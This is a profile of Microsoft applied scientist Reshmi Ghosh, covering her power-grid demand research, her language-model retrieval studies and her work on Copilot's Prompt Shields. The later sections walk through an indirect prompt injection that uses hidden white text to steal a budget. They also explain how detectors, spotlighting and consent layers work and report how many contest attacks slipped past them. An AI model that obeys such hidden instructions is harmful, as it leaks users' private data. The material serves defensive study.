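# Reshmi Ghosh: career and research at Microsoft

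## From civil engineering to Microsoft

Reshmi Ghosh is an applied scientist at Microsoft who works on protecting the company's Copilot assistants against malicious instructions. She trained as a civil engineer in Mumbai, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on machine learning for electricity systems, and joined Microsoft in October 2021. As of April 2026, Ghosh gave her title on her site as Senior Applied Scientist. Carnegie Mellon's 2026 alumni profile, *Reshmi Ghosh*, adds "Technical Lead".

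An applied scientist is a researcher at a technology company whose work can go into products. Microsoft AI's job notice for an *Applied Scientist* on the Bing search engine lists analysing data, training models and shipping them to production. Its notice for a *Senior Applied Scientist* on Copilot describes the job as between research and engineering.

The products Ghosh works on use large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word of a passage well enough to produce whole passages. Copilot is Microsoft's name for its assistants built on these models, including one that searches a company's mail and documents. A language model's training data contains nothing about last week's budget meeting, so the assistant has to look up such information, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When an employee asks a question, a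 search system fetches the e-mails and files that seem relevant, and the software passes them to the model together with the question. The model then uses those documents to write its answer. A document from a stranger can reach the model by the same route, a problem that Ghosh's security work addresses.

### From offshore wind to the power grid

Ghosh earned a B.Tech in civil engineering from the University of Mumbai in May 2016 and moved to Carnegie Mellon the same year. She completed a master's degree in civil and environmental engineering in December 2017 and another in engineering and public policy in May 2020. These dates come from a résumé that Ghosh wrote in about 2022, and they match the class years Carnegie Mellon lists for her (2017, 2020 and 2021).

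Ghosh came to electricity research through offshore wind. According to the timeline on an older version of her site, she stayed on after her first master's as a research intern with H. Scott Matthews, a Carnegie Mellon professor, and studied the costs and risks of deep-sea mining and wind farms in the Atlantic. In January 2018, CMU Portugal, a partnership between the university and Portuguese institutions, gave her a doctoral fellowship to work on a related project with eight member institutions. In April 2020, she joined Michael Craig's group at the University of Michigan to work on the reliability of future power grids. She defended her thesis in October 2021.

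The thesis grew out of a gap in the data. Hourly weather records go back to 1980, but the hourly demand records that Ghosh could use began in 2015. A grid has to meet demand in every hour of the year. Wind and solar output depend on the weather, and so does demand, because people use air conditioning when it is hot and electric heating when it is cold. Planners of a grid with a lot of wind and solar power therefore need to know how often high demand falls in hours with little wind or sun. Annual totals don't show this, and a few years of hourly records are not enough because the worst combinations are rare.

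Earlier American studies had worked around this by repeating one representative year's demand for three decades. The repeated demand did not match the weather in other years, so a heat wave in an earlier summer would affect the solar and wind figures but not demand. In *Reconstruction of Long-Term Historical Electricity Demand Data*, Ghosh, Craig and colleagues (2021) instead tried to estimate demand for the missing hours. The paper appeared at a workshop on climate change at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Her co-authors were Craig, Matthews, Constantine Samaras (her adviser at Carnegie Mellon) and Laure Berti-Equille.

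They called the method back-forecasting. The models learn from recent years how demand depends on temperature and the calendar, then use temperatures from 1980 to 2014 to estimate what demand would have been. For Dallas, the main case, the team had about 43,800 hourly demand records from the Texas grid operator for 2015 to 2019, and matching temperatures from a NASA reanalysis, which consistently reconstructs past weather from observations. They trained the models on 2016 to 2019 and tested them on 2015. Besides temperature, the models received the hour, day of the week, month and year.

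The simplest model was a piecewise linear regression, which fits a separate straight line to each band of temperatures. The team's preferred model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. It used the past 24 hours of temperatures for each estimate. In their slides for the talk, *Reconstruction of multidecadal historical hourly demand data*, Ghosh, Craig and Matthews added CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in demand that a model accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit.

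| Model (Dallas, from the slides) | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute percentage error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise regression | 1,693 | 11.3% | 0.73 |
| CatBoost | 1,501 | 9% | 0.81 |
| LSTM | 1,485 | 7% | 0.87 |

The paper gives the regression's squared-error figure as 1,643, while the slides give 1,693. That difference is small, but the last column has a bigger inconsistency. On any one set of hours, R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of demand. If an error of 1,643 goes with an R² of 0.73, an error of 1,485 should go with about 0.78, but the reported value is 0.87. Perhaps the team calculated the two measures on different hours. Either way, the LSTM came first on every measure, though its squared error was only about 1% better than CatBoost's. The team also chose the network's settings by its score on the held-back data, which tends to make the winning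 model look better than it is.

The LSTM was much less accurate in winter than in summer. When Ghosh and colleagues split the held-back results by season, its R² was 0.83 in summer and 0.48 in winter, when the regression's was 0.21. In a Dallas summer, demand rises with temperature, but in the cooler months the relationship isn't linear, and one model could not fit both. Using a separate model for each season raised R² to 0.94 in summer and 0.76 in winter. The paper defines winter as October to December, though. In the slides, which define it as December to February, the separate winter model reached only 0.67. The different months may well explain the drop, although the slides also describe a slightly different network. Changing the architecture did not solve the problem, and the researchers suspected that the model needed other weather variables, such as humidity, and special treatment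 of extreme cold spells. This weakness matters to planners because a grid has to withstand extreme cold.

They then tried the same settings on the Boston area. The summer model did about as well there, with an average error of 6% and an R² of 0.80, and the winter results were again worse. The reconstructed peaks for the twenty highest summer hours varied a lot from year to year in Dallas, but drifted slightly downward around Boston between 1980 and 2014. They concluded that each balancing authority, the body that keeps supply and demand equal in its area, needs its own model. The United States had 66 of these authorities, and the team planned to cover them all.

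Nobody can check the estimates for 1980 to 2014 against real hourly demand, because they were made to fill in missing records. The four recent years of training data also contain no information about how many people lived in Dallas in 1985, or how many of them had air conditioning. The estimates for 1985 are therefore best read as the demand that a city of the late 2010s would have had in that year's weather. This makes them arguably more useful for planning, though not quite a historical record.

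Other groups have since filled much of the gap. A US Department of Energy dataset, *Hourly Electricity Demand Projections for Eight Combined Climate and Socioeconomic Scenarios*, includes simulated hourly demand from 1980 to 2019 for 54 balancing authorities. *DemandCast* (2025) uses gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes CatBoost, and covers 56 countries with an average error of 9.2%.

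### What carried over to language

In Carnegie Mellon University's alumni profile, Ghosh explains her change of field by saying that her training there taught her to "abstract complexity, formalize uncertainty and reason through solutions step by step". She says this foundation let her work "under the hood" of AI systems and stress-test new models before customers get them.

Another, more technical link, which she does not mention in the profile, is that hourly electricity demand and sentences are both sequences. Before the current generation of language models, the LSTM was a standard tool for text and speech, and two of the projects on Ghosh's résumé used it for speech, one to transcribe recordings and one to identify individual sounds. On her site, she also describes rebuilding the demand data using sequence-to-sequence models with attention, a technique developed for machine translation.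 By the time she left the university, she had used much of the technology of language research, mostly on electricity data.

### The rotational programme

She joined Microsoft through the Microsoft AI Development Acceleration Program (MAIDAP) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Microsoft introduced it in 2017 to bring new graduates into AI work, with a first cohort of 15. Members are full-time employees who spend two years moving between product groups, building AI features for each. Afterwards they can join one of the teams that sponsored their projects, according to Microsoft's *Software Engineer 2* (2025), a job notice for the programme. Ghosh belonged to the fourth cohort. Microsoft expected the third to start in August 2020, according to its *First MAIDAP cohort reflects on two-year program rotation completion* (2020). USC Viterbi's *Microsoft Job Opportunities* (2025) advertised places in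 a ninth cohort, to start in July 2026.

Ghosh says the programme accepted 0.1% of applicants. Carnegie Mellon University gives the same rate, saying she was one of about 20 people chosen from almost 20,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the university may have got its numbers from her, and Microsoft's account of the first cohort gives its size but not the number of applicants. Ghosh describes a two-year rotational programme in applied machine learning research, while the university describes an annual "AI Responsibility incubator". Microsoft's descriptions support Ghosh's version, since they present a general programme for putting AI into products. The university probably described her first job in terms of her later speciality.

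That first job had little to do with safety. Ghosh's title in 2022 was Data and Applied Scientist II, and her résumé lists two rotations in Microsoft's 2022 financial year, which ran from July 2021 to June 2022. In the first, with the company's cloud service, Azure, she built a system that searched terabytes of performance data daily for anomalies, and a software package that measured how closely those anomalies tracked customers' responses. This work was close to her thesis, which also dealt with anomalies in long time series.

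In the second rotation she worked on a model that predicts which command a Word or PowerPoint user will want next. She designed a new loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, so that the model learned from rewards and penalties. By her account, the predictions served four million customers. She also built a prototype to suggest rarely used commands. People mostly click on what the software already shows them, so a model that learns from clicks will keep recommending the same popular commands. To correct for this bias, she used counterfactual learning to rank, which accounts for what users never had the chance to choose. She reports a 7% gain in the performance metrics.

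Her résumé also lists a hackathon project in which she tried several models for predicting the root cause of a fault from the text of an incident ticket. A support vector machine, a method from the 1990s, reached about 89% accuracy and beat the language model BERT. In early 2022 she was a semi-finalist in a company challenge on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, with a project to let non-programmers query databases.

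Her talks that year covered similar subjects. In April she spoke at the data science conference ODSC East, and she also gave a guest lecture at Carnegie Mellon on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In July she gave a talk to Bay Area Women in Machine Learning & Data Science, *The use of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning for improving products*. A contextual bandit is a program that picks one option to suit the situation and then learns the reward for that option only, which is much the same difficulty as with the Office commands. She also helped to organise the Boston chapter of Women in Machine Learning and Data Science, and she mentors AI students in the Boston area. In 2026 Carnegie Mellon named her one of 16 Tartans on the Rise, an award for alumni who graduated in the last ten years (Pound, *CMU recognizes the 2026 class of Tartans on the Rise*).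 The university wrote its profile of her for that award, so its praise needs some discounting.

### The move to Copilot

After her work on search and command prediction, Ghosh joined a task force to deliver a "first-of-its kind Generative AI solution", according to her Microsoft staff page, *Reshmi Ghosh*. The page does not include the date, the product's name or which parts she built. The product was probably one of the Copilots, since the page describes her current work on them. She probably wrote the page herself, since it switches at one point from "she" to "my doctorate degree".

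In February 2023, when she posted the last news item on her site, it still listed her in Microsoft's Office of Applied Research, then the home of MAIDAP. She later moved to Microsoft Search, Assistant and Intelligence (MSAI in her current title). In a profile published by Microsoft, a manager there says its applied science teams work with Microsoft Research on search, summarisation and writing features in Outlook, Teams, Word and other products. Microsoft says Ghosh leads research on safeguards for the Copilots against jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its rules, and works to get those safeguards into the products. The university also credits her with pioneering Prompt Shields, Microsoft's filter for such attacks.

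She kept publishing while doing product work, often with university partners. She wrote about dividing conversations into topics with a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and in 2024 she co-wrote a study of how models use retrieved documents. Since 2025, her papers have included work on bidirectional human-AI alignment, the study of how people and AI systems should adapt to each other.

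## How language models use the text they are given

When Copilot answers a question using a company's email, the quality of the answer depends on how the model uses the text that the search system fetches. Between 2022 and 2025, Ghosh worked on several versions of this problem with graduate students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Soundararajan Srinivasan of Microsoft and Samyadeep Basu of the University of Maryland were co-authors on every paper described here. Basu also worked at Microsoft for part of that time.

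### Splitting a conversation by subject

Topic segmentation means dividing a text where its subject changes. If software can do this reliably, a search for the budget in a long chat can return only the ten relevant lines. Most earlier methods came from work on tidy, edited text. Ghosh, Kajal and colleagues (2022) tested whether these methods also worked on chats in *Topic Segmentation in the Wild*. Ghosh, Kajal and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account in *Topic Segmentation of Semi-Structured and Unstructured Conversational Datasets using Language Models*.

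The usual training material was Wiki-727K, a set of 727,746 English documents divided into segments according to their tables of contents. For chats, the team used BOLT and Amazon's Topical Chat. BOLT contains 9,155 English conversations from WhatsApp, iMessage and similar services, full of abbreviations and unfinished sentences. Topical Chat has more than 8,000 conversations on eight broad subjects, written in complete sentences.

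They treated the task as deciding whether a segment ends after each sentence. One of their models, cross-segment BERT, takes up to 250 word pieces on either side of a possible break and estimates the probability that the break is real. BERT is an early language model, used more for classifying text than for writing it. A variant using RoBERTa, a related model, scored about the same. The third model, a hierarchical Bi-LSTM, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, then processes the sequence in both directions.

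The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted breaks that are real) with recall (the share of real breaks that the model finds). A perfect model scores 1. A break that is one sentence off counts as a miss.

| Training | BERT, Topical Chat | Bi-LSTM, Topical Chat | BERT, BOLT | Bi-LSTM, BOLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-727K only | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.487 | 0.005 |
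| Wiki-727K, then the target chats | 0.725 | 0.931 | 0.489 | 0.406 |
| Target chats only | 0.764 | 0.951 | 0.569 | 0.443 |

In every column, the models did best when trained only on chats like those in the test, without Wiki-727K. About 1,100 training documents from BOLT, or 1,030 from Topical Chat, were enough. This went against the usual practice of training first on a large general collection and then adjusting the model to the target. The researchers attribute the result to people in a chat changing the subject quickly and without warning, which an encyclopedia article doesn't do.

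They call this training "from scratch", but the BERT model had already learned English from a large body of general text. The extra round of segmentation training on Wiki-727K turned out to be useless.

Both versions also give two different scores for BERT trained on BOLT alone, 0.499 in the text and 0.569 in the table. The table is probably right, because the team describes a later improvement to 0.575 as slight. If 0.499 were correct, the advantage over the Wikipedia route would be only 0.01.

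A bigger problem is that the topic breaks were artificial. Neither chat collection had topic boundaries marked in a form the team could use, so they made each document by joining five snippets of conversation and labelled the joins as breaks. Each snippet seems to have been a whole conversation, since 1,815 BOLT documents of five conversations each would account for 9,075 of the 9,155 in the collection. If so, the models were learning to find where one chat ends and an unrelated one begins, which is probably easier than finding a change of subject within a single chat.

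This might also explain the Bi-LSTM's odd scores. Segments in Topical Chat are almost all the same length, averaging 21.8 sentences with a standard deviation of 1.75, so a model that reads the whole document in order could do very well by learning roughly how long a segment lasts. In BOLT, where segment lengths have a standard deviation larger than their average, the Bi-LSTM scored less than half as much. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that cross-segment BERT was better on almost all the tests, but the Bi-LSTM easily beat it on Topical Chat after training on that collection.

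Breaks are rare, about one sentence in eleven in BOLT, so a model can get most sentences right by never predicting one. Ghosh and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to give errors on break sentences a weight of 0.8 and errors on all others 0.2. The second was focal loss, a formula from object detection that also reduces the penalty on sentences the model already classifies with confidence:

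loss = −α (1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, α is the class weight and γ controls how sharply the loss shrinks for easy cases. The team set γ to 2. This multiplies the loss by 0.01 for a sentence at p = 0.9 and by 0.25 for one at p = 0.5, so training concentrates on the hard cases. On BOLT, BERT's score rose from 0.569 to 0.575 with the class weights and to 0.580 with focal loss. On Topical Chat, it rose from 0.764 to 0.767 and 0.778, respectively. The gains are small, though consistent for BERT. The models are tiny by current standards, and their scores are a poor guide to how a 2026 assistant would handle the same chats.

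A second project with Amherst students looked at which parts of a network change when it learns a task. In *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023) used only 100 examples to score each layer of BERT by its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the layer's parameters. Retraining five or fewer of the top-ranked layers came within about five percentage points of retraining the whole model on almost all of the standard language tests, and sometimes did better. The method did worse on some tests that require reasoning from one sentence to another. The researchers had not yet compared it with LoRA, a popular alternative that takes less computation than retraining the whole model.

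### Memory or context

A model that answers a factual question with the help of retrieved documents can get the answer from the documents or from its parametric knowledge, which is what it stored in its weights during training. Both sources often give the same answer, so it is hard to tell from the output which one the model used. In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by intervening inside the model. Ghosh lists this short paper under BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models. A longer paper from the same investigation also came out in 2024, and the bibliography site CSAuthors lists a version of it in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on web search and data mining.

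Their main method, causal tracing, comes from earlier work by Kevin Meng and others on editing facts in language models. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Causal tracing measures how much one hidden state affects the answer, using three runs of the same prompt, such as "Eavan Boland was born in", to which the answer is Dublin.

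1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Eavan Boland", so that the model can no longer tell who the sentence is about. The probability of "Dublin" drops.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. Then they measure how much of the probability returns.

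The indirect effect of that state is the difference between the last two runs:

IE = P(answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Suppose "Dublin" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted one, and restoring one state raises the corrupted run's probability to 0.45. The indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. If the state at the same position has an indirect effect of 0.15 on a second prompt, the average indirect effect over the two prompts is 0.25. The actual average covers the whole dataset of 1,209 prompts about known facts.

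Meng's group had found that the most influential position is the last token of the subject, here the end of "Boland", where the model seems to retrieve what it has stored about her. Ghosh and colleagues therefore measured the effect at that position with and without a passage of context before the prompt. They used two open models, LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion). When they added the context, the average indirect effect fell to about a tenth in LLaMA-2 and about a thirty-fifth in Phi-2.

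The other two methods examine attention, which moves information from one token to another. The last token of the prompt matters most because the model predicts the next word from that token's state. An attention contribution is how much an earlier token adds to that state. When the prompt included context, the subject's average contribution fell by a factor of about 1.6 in LLaMA-2 and 7 in Phi-2, and the context token containing the answer contributed far more than the subject did.

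The researchers used an attention knockout to block the direct connection between the subject and the last token, setting the attention score between them to minus infinity so that its weight became zero. Without context, this reduced the probability of the right answer by 20% in LLaMA-2 and 25% in Phi-2, compared with under 5% when context was provided. Ghosh and colleagues call this a "shortcut", in which the model copies the answer from the passage and makes little use of what it has stored.

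The three methods agree on the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain. The longer paper reports that, without context, the same knockout causes a drop of 95% for LLaMA-2 and nearly 60% for Phi-2, which suggests a very different level of dependence on that one connection.

A small indirect effect in the causal tracing shows that the model could do without its stored knowledge, but not that it had stopped retrieving it. If the passage in front of the question contains "Dublin", noise on "Eavan Boland" may hardly lower the probability of "Dublin", say from 0.80 to 0.75. Restoring a hidden state can then recover only about 0.05, however much the model has stored about the poet. The knockouts have the same weakness, since they remove one route to the answer while leaving another open. The attention contributions are better evidence on this point, because they are measured in an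 ordinary run.

The contexts also made copying easy. GPT-4 wrote them as five segments of about twenty words, only one of which contained the answer. According to the longer paper, the prompt told the model to answer from the context and not from prior knowledge. A model that copied was therefore following instructions. The answer in the context was correct, so the experiments don't cover the case that matters most in practice, where a document contradicts what the model learned in training.

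The researchers name the synthetic contexts and the small models as limitations. They had tried real retrieval from Wikipedia, but found that noise in the fetched documents made such sensitive measurements hard to control. They planned to test models above 13 billion parameters, longer contexts and a normal retrieval system.

Later work suggests that model size does affect how models use their context. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency of models to favour words that have already appeared in the context. Larger models were better at ignoring false claims there but worse at ignoring irrelevant words. The shortcut in LLaMA-2 and Phi-2 is therefore not necessarily a fixed property of language models. When a model relies heavily on its context, whoever writes the document has some control over the answer, which is also why hidden instructions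 are a security problem.

### Questions that need several documents

A model can't answer a question by copying from one passage when the answer is spread over two or more. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* includes a sample question about who the grandchild of Dambar Shah was. One document says Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah, and another says Krishna Shah was the father of Rudra Shah. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, and each move to a new document is a hop.

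In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, go wrong on such questions. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output) on questions from three public datasets. Each HotpotQA question comes with two useful documents and eight distractors. 2WikiMultiHopQA questions come with ten paragraphs and take two or four hops. MuSiQue questions, the hardest, come with twenty documents and take up to four hops, and a model can guess the answers to few of them from surface clues.

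The team compared the hops in each written answer with the hops the question required. They first tried four loose labels, such as "overthinking" and "faulty", but annotators could not apply them consistently. The final scheme has seven categories. Answers with the right number of hops fall into two categories, depending on whether the hops are all correct or only partly correct, and answers with too few hops are divided the same way. Answers with too many hops have either "trailing irrelevance", where the extra hops come after the required ones, or "early irrelevance", where they come before or in between. The seventh category is for answers in which the model misunderstood the question.

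In the Shah example, a model that stopped after the first document and answered "Krishna Shah" would have made one correct hop out of two. If it found Rudra Shah and then went through a third document about another ruler, the extra step would be trailing irrelevance, though the answer might still be right. Questions like this, where the text never states the relation directly, were the hardest type. The distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 10% of them correctly and misread 30%.

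The small models did much worse on questions that required more hops. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version followed the required path on 53% of two-hop questions in MuSiQue, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. The 70-billion-parameter version and Claude were steadier, but Claude still showed early irrelevance on 45% of four-hop questions, compared with 73% for the small Qwen model. Across the datasets, the most common failure was going to too many documents, and extra hops did more damage early in the chain than at the end.

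The annotators separately marked an answer as "overthinking" if it included useless details from the relevant documents or checked the same fact more than twice.

| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 22.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.9% | 18.7% | 53.3% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 19.1% | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 41.2% | 29.3% | 48.3% |
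| Distilled Qwen 14B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 26.5% | 41.3% | 61.7% |

Every model overthought more often on MuSiQue than on any other dataset, so the pattern by difficulty is fairly reliable. The ranking of the models is less reliable because the MuSiQue percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 questions, in which the gap between Claude and the large Llama model would be three answers.

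Yadav and colleagues go further and call overthinking a systematic cause of wrong answers. They report that on the two easier datasets, answers with overthinking were almost always wrong. But they also report near-perfect accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where between 19% and 41% of answers were marked as overthinking, and both can't be true. Perhaps they meant that most wrong answers involved overthinking, which is a much weaker claim. Even then, a hard question could cause both the overthinking and the error. Testing whether overthinking causes errors would require cutting it short and seeing whether accuracy improved.

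They similarly claim that correct answers came almost exclusively from fully correct sequences of hops. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception on MuSiQue, where its answers were highly accurate but its written reasoning matched the required path much less often. The model may have reached those answers by a route it did not write down. The researchers cite evidence that written reasoning is often a justification made up afterwards, and their method can only count written hops.

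Labelling by hand took about four minutes per answer on MuSiQue, so the team also had GPT-4.1 mini label answers by first listing the hops and then choosing a category. This was about twenty times faster. The model's agreement with the human annotators was as high as 92.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Agreement was lowest on MuSiQue, the dataset that took the most work to label by hand, where it ranged from 46.6% to 78.3%.

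The study's rates reflect early 2025, and several generations of stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. Researchers are still studying overthinking. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues examined its structure in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days Later"?* (2026). Ghosh's group doesn't seem to have followed up. In June 2026, CSAuthors listed only two papers by her after August 2025: the conference version of the longer retrieval paper and one on security.

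### Ghosh's part in the work

Ghosh is the first author of both segmentation papers and the short retrieval paper. She is fifth of eight authors on the 2023 paper and fifth of ten on the 2025 paper. Each list starts with four Amherst students who share equal credit, and both papers give her e-mail address for correspondence. First authors in machine learning have usually done most of the experiments, so she seems to have moved from running projects herself to supervising them, although the short retrieval paper came after the 2023 paper.

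According to Ghosh's site, the major machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the first segmentation paper in October 2022, and the IntelliSys conference accepted the fuller one for September 2023.

Microsoft also credits her with leading research collaborations with MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. None of the five papers has an author from MIT, and the collaborations have no obvious public result comparable to the papers with Amherst. A joint paper may exist elsewhere in her bibliography, or the work may be unpublished.

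## Protecting Copilot against hidden instructions

Ghosh's security work deals with two kinds of attack on language models, which differ in who writes the malicious text. In a jailbreak, the user writes it to make the model break its rules. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding the text in material that the model will read for the user, such as an e-mail, a web page or a shared file.

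The same words can be an ordinary command when the user types them and an attack when they arrive inside a stranger's e-mail. Zarfati (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to find recent important e-mails and forward them to an address. Jailbreaks are often easier to recognise because many of them openly tell the model to ignore its instructions or to play a character without rules.

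### How a hidden instruction reaches the model

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to summarise a supplier's proposal. The file contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for Copilot to find the latest budget and send it to an outside address.

1. The employee types the request. A filter can check it at this point, but there is nothing wrong with it.
2. The software fetches the proposal and extracts its text, including the white line. A filter can check the document here, before the model reads it.
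3. The software joins its own instructions, the employee's request and the proposal into one prompt.
4. The model reads the prompt and responds. If it takes the white line as a command, it may ask the software to search the employee's files and send what it finds.
5. The software shows the answer or carries out the action. Ordinary code can still refuse the action here, or ask the employee first.

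The problem starts at step 3. The model receives a single sequence of tokens and has been trained to follow instructions in plain language, but nothing in a sentence proves who wrote it. Developers can label the parts of the prompt and train the model to prioritize the user's words, but it may still fail to do so. Models also rely heavily on whatever text they receive, as Ghosh's retrieval research found.

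### What Prompt Shields reads and returns

Prompt Shields is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft released the first part in November 2023 as Jailbreak Risk Detection. In March 2024 it added a detector for indirect attacks and named the pair Prompt Shields.

Microsoft's documentation page *Prompt Shields in Microsoft Foundry* explains how customers can use the filter in their own AI applications. The filter can check what users enter and what tools such as search return. In a user's prompt, it looks for attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversations, role-play and encoded text. In documents, it also looks for commands to steal or delete data, commit fraud, spread malware or make the assistant unusable.

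The filter returns two true-or-false values. "Detected" means it found an attack, and "filtered" means the service blocked the text. The developer chooses whether to block attacks or only annotate them. In annotate mode, the filter marks an attack as detected but not filtered, and the text reaches the model unless the developer's own code stops it. These are the options for outside customers, and Microsoft may well configure Copilot differently.

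Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem, because almost all documents are harmless. Suppose an assistant reads a million documents a day and 100 of them contain attacks. A filter that catches 60% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will stop 60 attacks and about 10,000 ordinary files, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. Employees who can't get a summary of an ordinary contract will soon want the filter turned off. The other 40 attacks will still reach the model, and each can expose anything the assistant can open.

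Making a filter stricter about what counts as an attack reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. *PromptShield* (2025), which despite its name is not Microsoft's product, measured this with a popular detector called PromptGuard. At its default setting, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. At a setting with about 1% false alarms, it caught only 12.8% of the attacks.

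Microsoft advises customers who get too many false alarms to switch from blocking to annotating, or to consider exempting trusted sources from document checks. Both options have drawbacks. For example, if an attacker takes over an exempted supplier's mailbox, the filter never checks the attacker's e-mails.

### The layers around the filter

Microsoft uses Prompt Shields as one of several layers of defence. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, published in July 2025, divides these layers into probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack.

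The first layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions in which a developer can tell the model not to obey commands in documents. The second, spotlighting, changes the document so that the model can recognise it as outside material. The software can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between words, or encode the whole text in a scheme such as base64. The developer then uses the system prompt to tell the model not to follow any instructions in text marked this way. Both layers make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions, but neither guarantees that it won't.

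Spotlighting also has drawbacks. Foundry uses the base64 version, which makes text longer and more expensive to process, and a large document may no longer fit within the model's input limit. Microsoft leaves spotlighting off by default in Foundry.

Prompt Shields, the detection layer, is also probabilistic. Microsoft trained it on known attacks in several languages and keeps updating it. The company says that reliably detecting every injection is still an open research problem, so it designs its products on the assumption that some will get through.

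The last layer limits what a successful injection can do. Companies can use sensitivity labels to keep certain files away from Copilot. Microsoft also blocks known ways of getting data out, such as images and links whose web addresses carry stolen text to an attacker's server. Some actions require the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an e-mail in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

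In the example of the supplier's proposal, any of these could protect the budget even if Prompt Shields missed the white line. Ordinary access permissions would not be enough, because the assistant uses the permissions of the employee, who may be allowed to see the budget.

### Ghosh's part in the defence

In her Carnegie Mellon alumni profile, Ghosh says her team develops filters to "detect and prevent data exfiltration attempts", in which an attacker tries to extract private data. She describes a user uploading a prompt along with a third-party document that contains hidden malicious instructions. She adds that the risks around AI search and agents are "continuously evolving".

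According to her Microsoft staff page, Ghosh's work on jailbreaks is mainly for the Microsoft 365 chat assistant, and she also studies the security risks of putting language models into products and how easily generative AI fails in different situations.

Elizabeth Speed wrote in the university's profile that Ghosh "pioneered" Prompt Shields. Microsoft's posts about the filter neither confirm this nor rule it out. Zarfati credits the Azure OpenAI Service and Azure AI Content Safety teams, and Microsoft credits the same teams in its later announcement of the full release. Ghosh belongs to a different group, MSAI. She is not among the eight people thanked at the end of the July 2025 account, but the thanks are for help with the post, not for building the filter.

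Only the profile supports the word "pioneered". Her staff page doesn't mention Prompt Shields, and there is no obvious patent on it in her name. She may have built an early version for Copilot that the Azure teams turned into a product, or she may have worked on one part of it.

Her part in one piece of security research is easier to establish, as she is eighth of 21 authors on a paper about a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Contestants wrote defences to stop a model from revealing a secret in its instructions, and attacks to extract the secret. The attackers typed directly to the model, so the contest was closer to jailbreaking than to hiding instructions in documents.

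### How many attacks the filter catches

Speed also writes, in her own words rather than Ghosh's, that a malicious prompt that slips through is "recognized, neutralized and tossed out before any mischief happens".

The best public test of this assurance is a contest that Microsoft researchers helped to organise. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 participants tried to trick a simulated e-mail assistant into sending a message its user had not asked for. They made 461,640 attempts in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Three of Ghosh's co-authors on the SaTML paper, Sahar Abdelnabi, Ahmed Salem and Giovanni Cherubin, also co-wrote *LLMail-Inject*, but Ghosh did not.

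Afterwards, the researchers ran each detector on all the attacks that had made the assistant call its sending function, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. They tested two versions of Prompt Shields. They also tested TaskTracker, which examines a model's internal activity for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task, and an "LLM judge", a language model instructed to flag injections. To count false alarms, they used 1,000 real e-mails from the energy company Enron.

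| Detector | Caught, phase 1 | Caught, phase 2 | False alarms, Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, older and newer versions | 60% and 68% | 43% and 49% | 0% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

Prompt Shields missed about a third of the attacks at best and more than half at worst. It was also the only detector with no false alarms, which matters a great deal when almost all e-mail is harmless. The researchers set a strict detection threshold of 0.99, which probably explains both results. A looser threshold would presumably have caught more attacks but flagged more ordinary e-mail. Finding no false alarms in 1,000 e-mails is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million.

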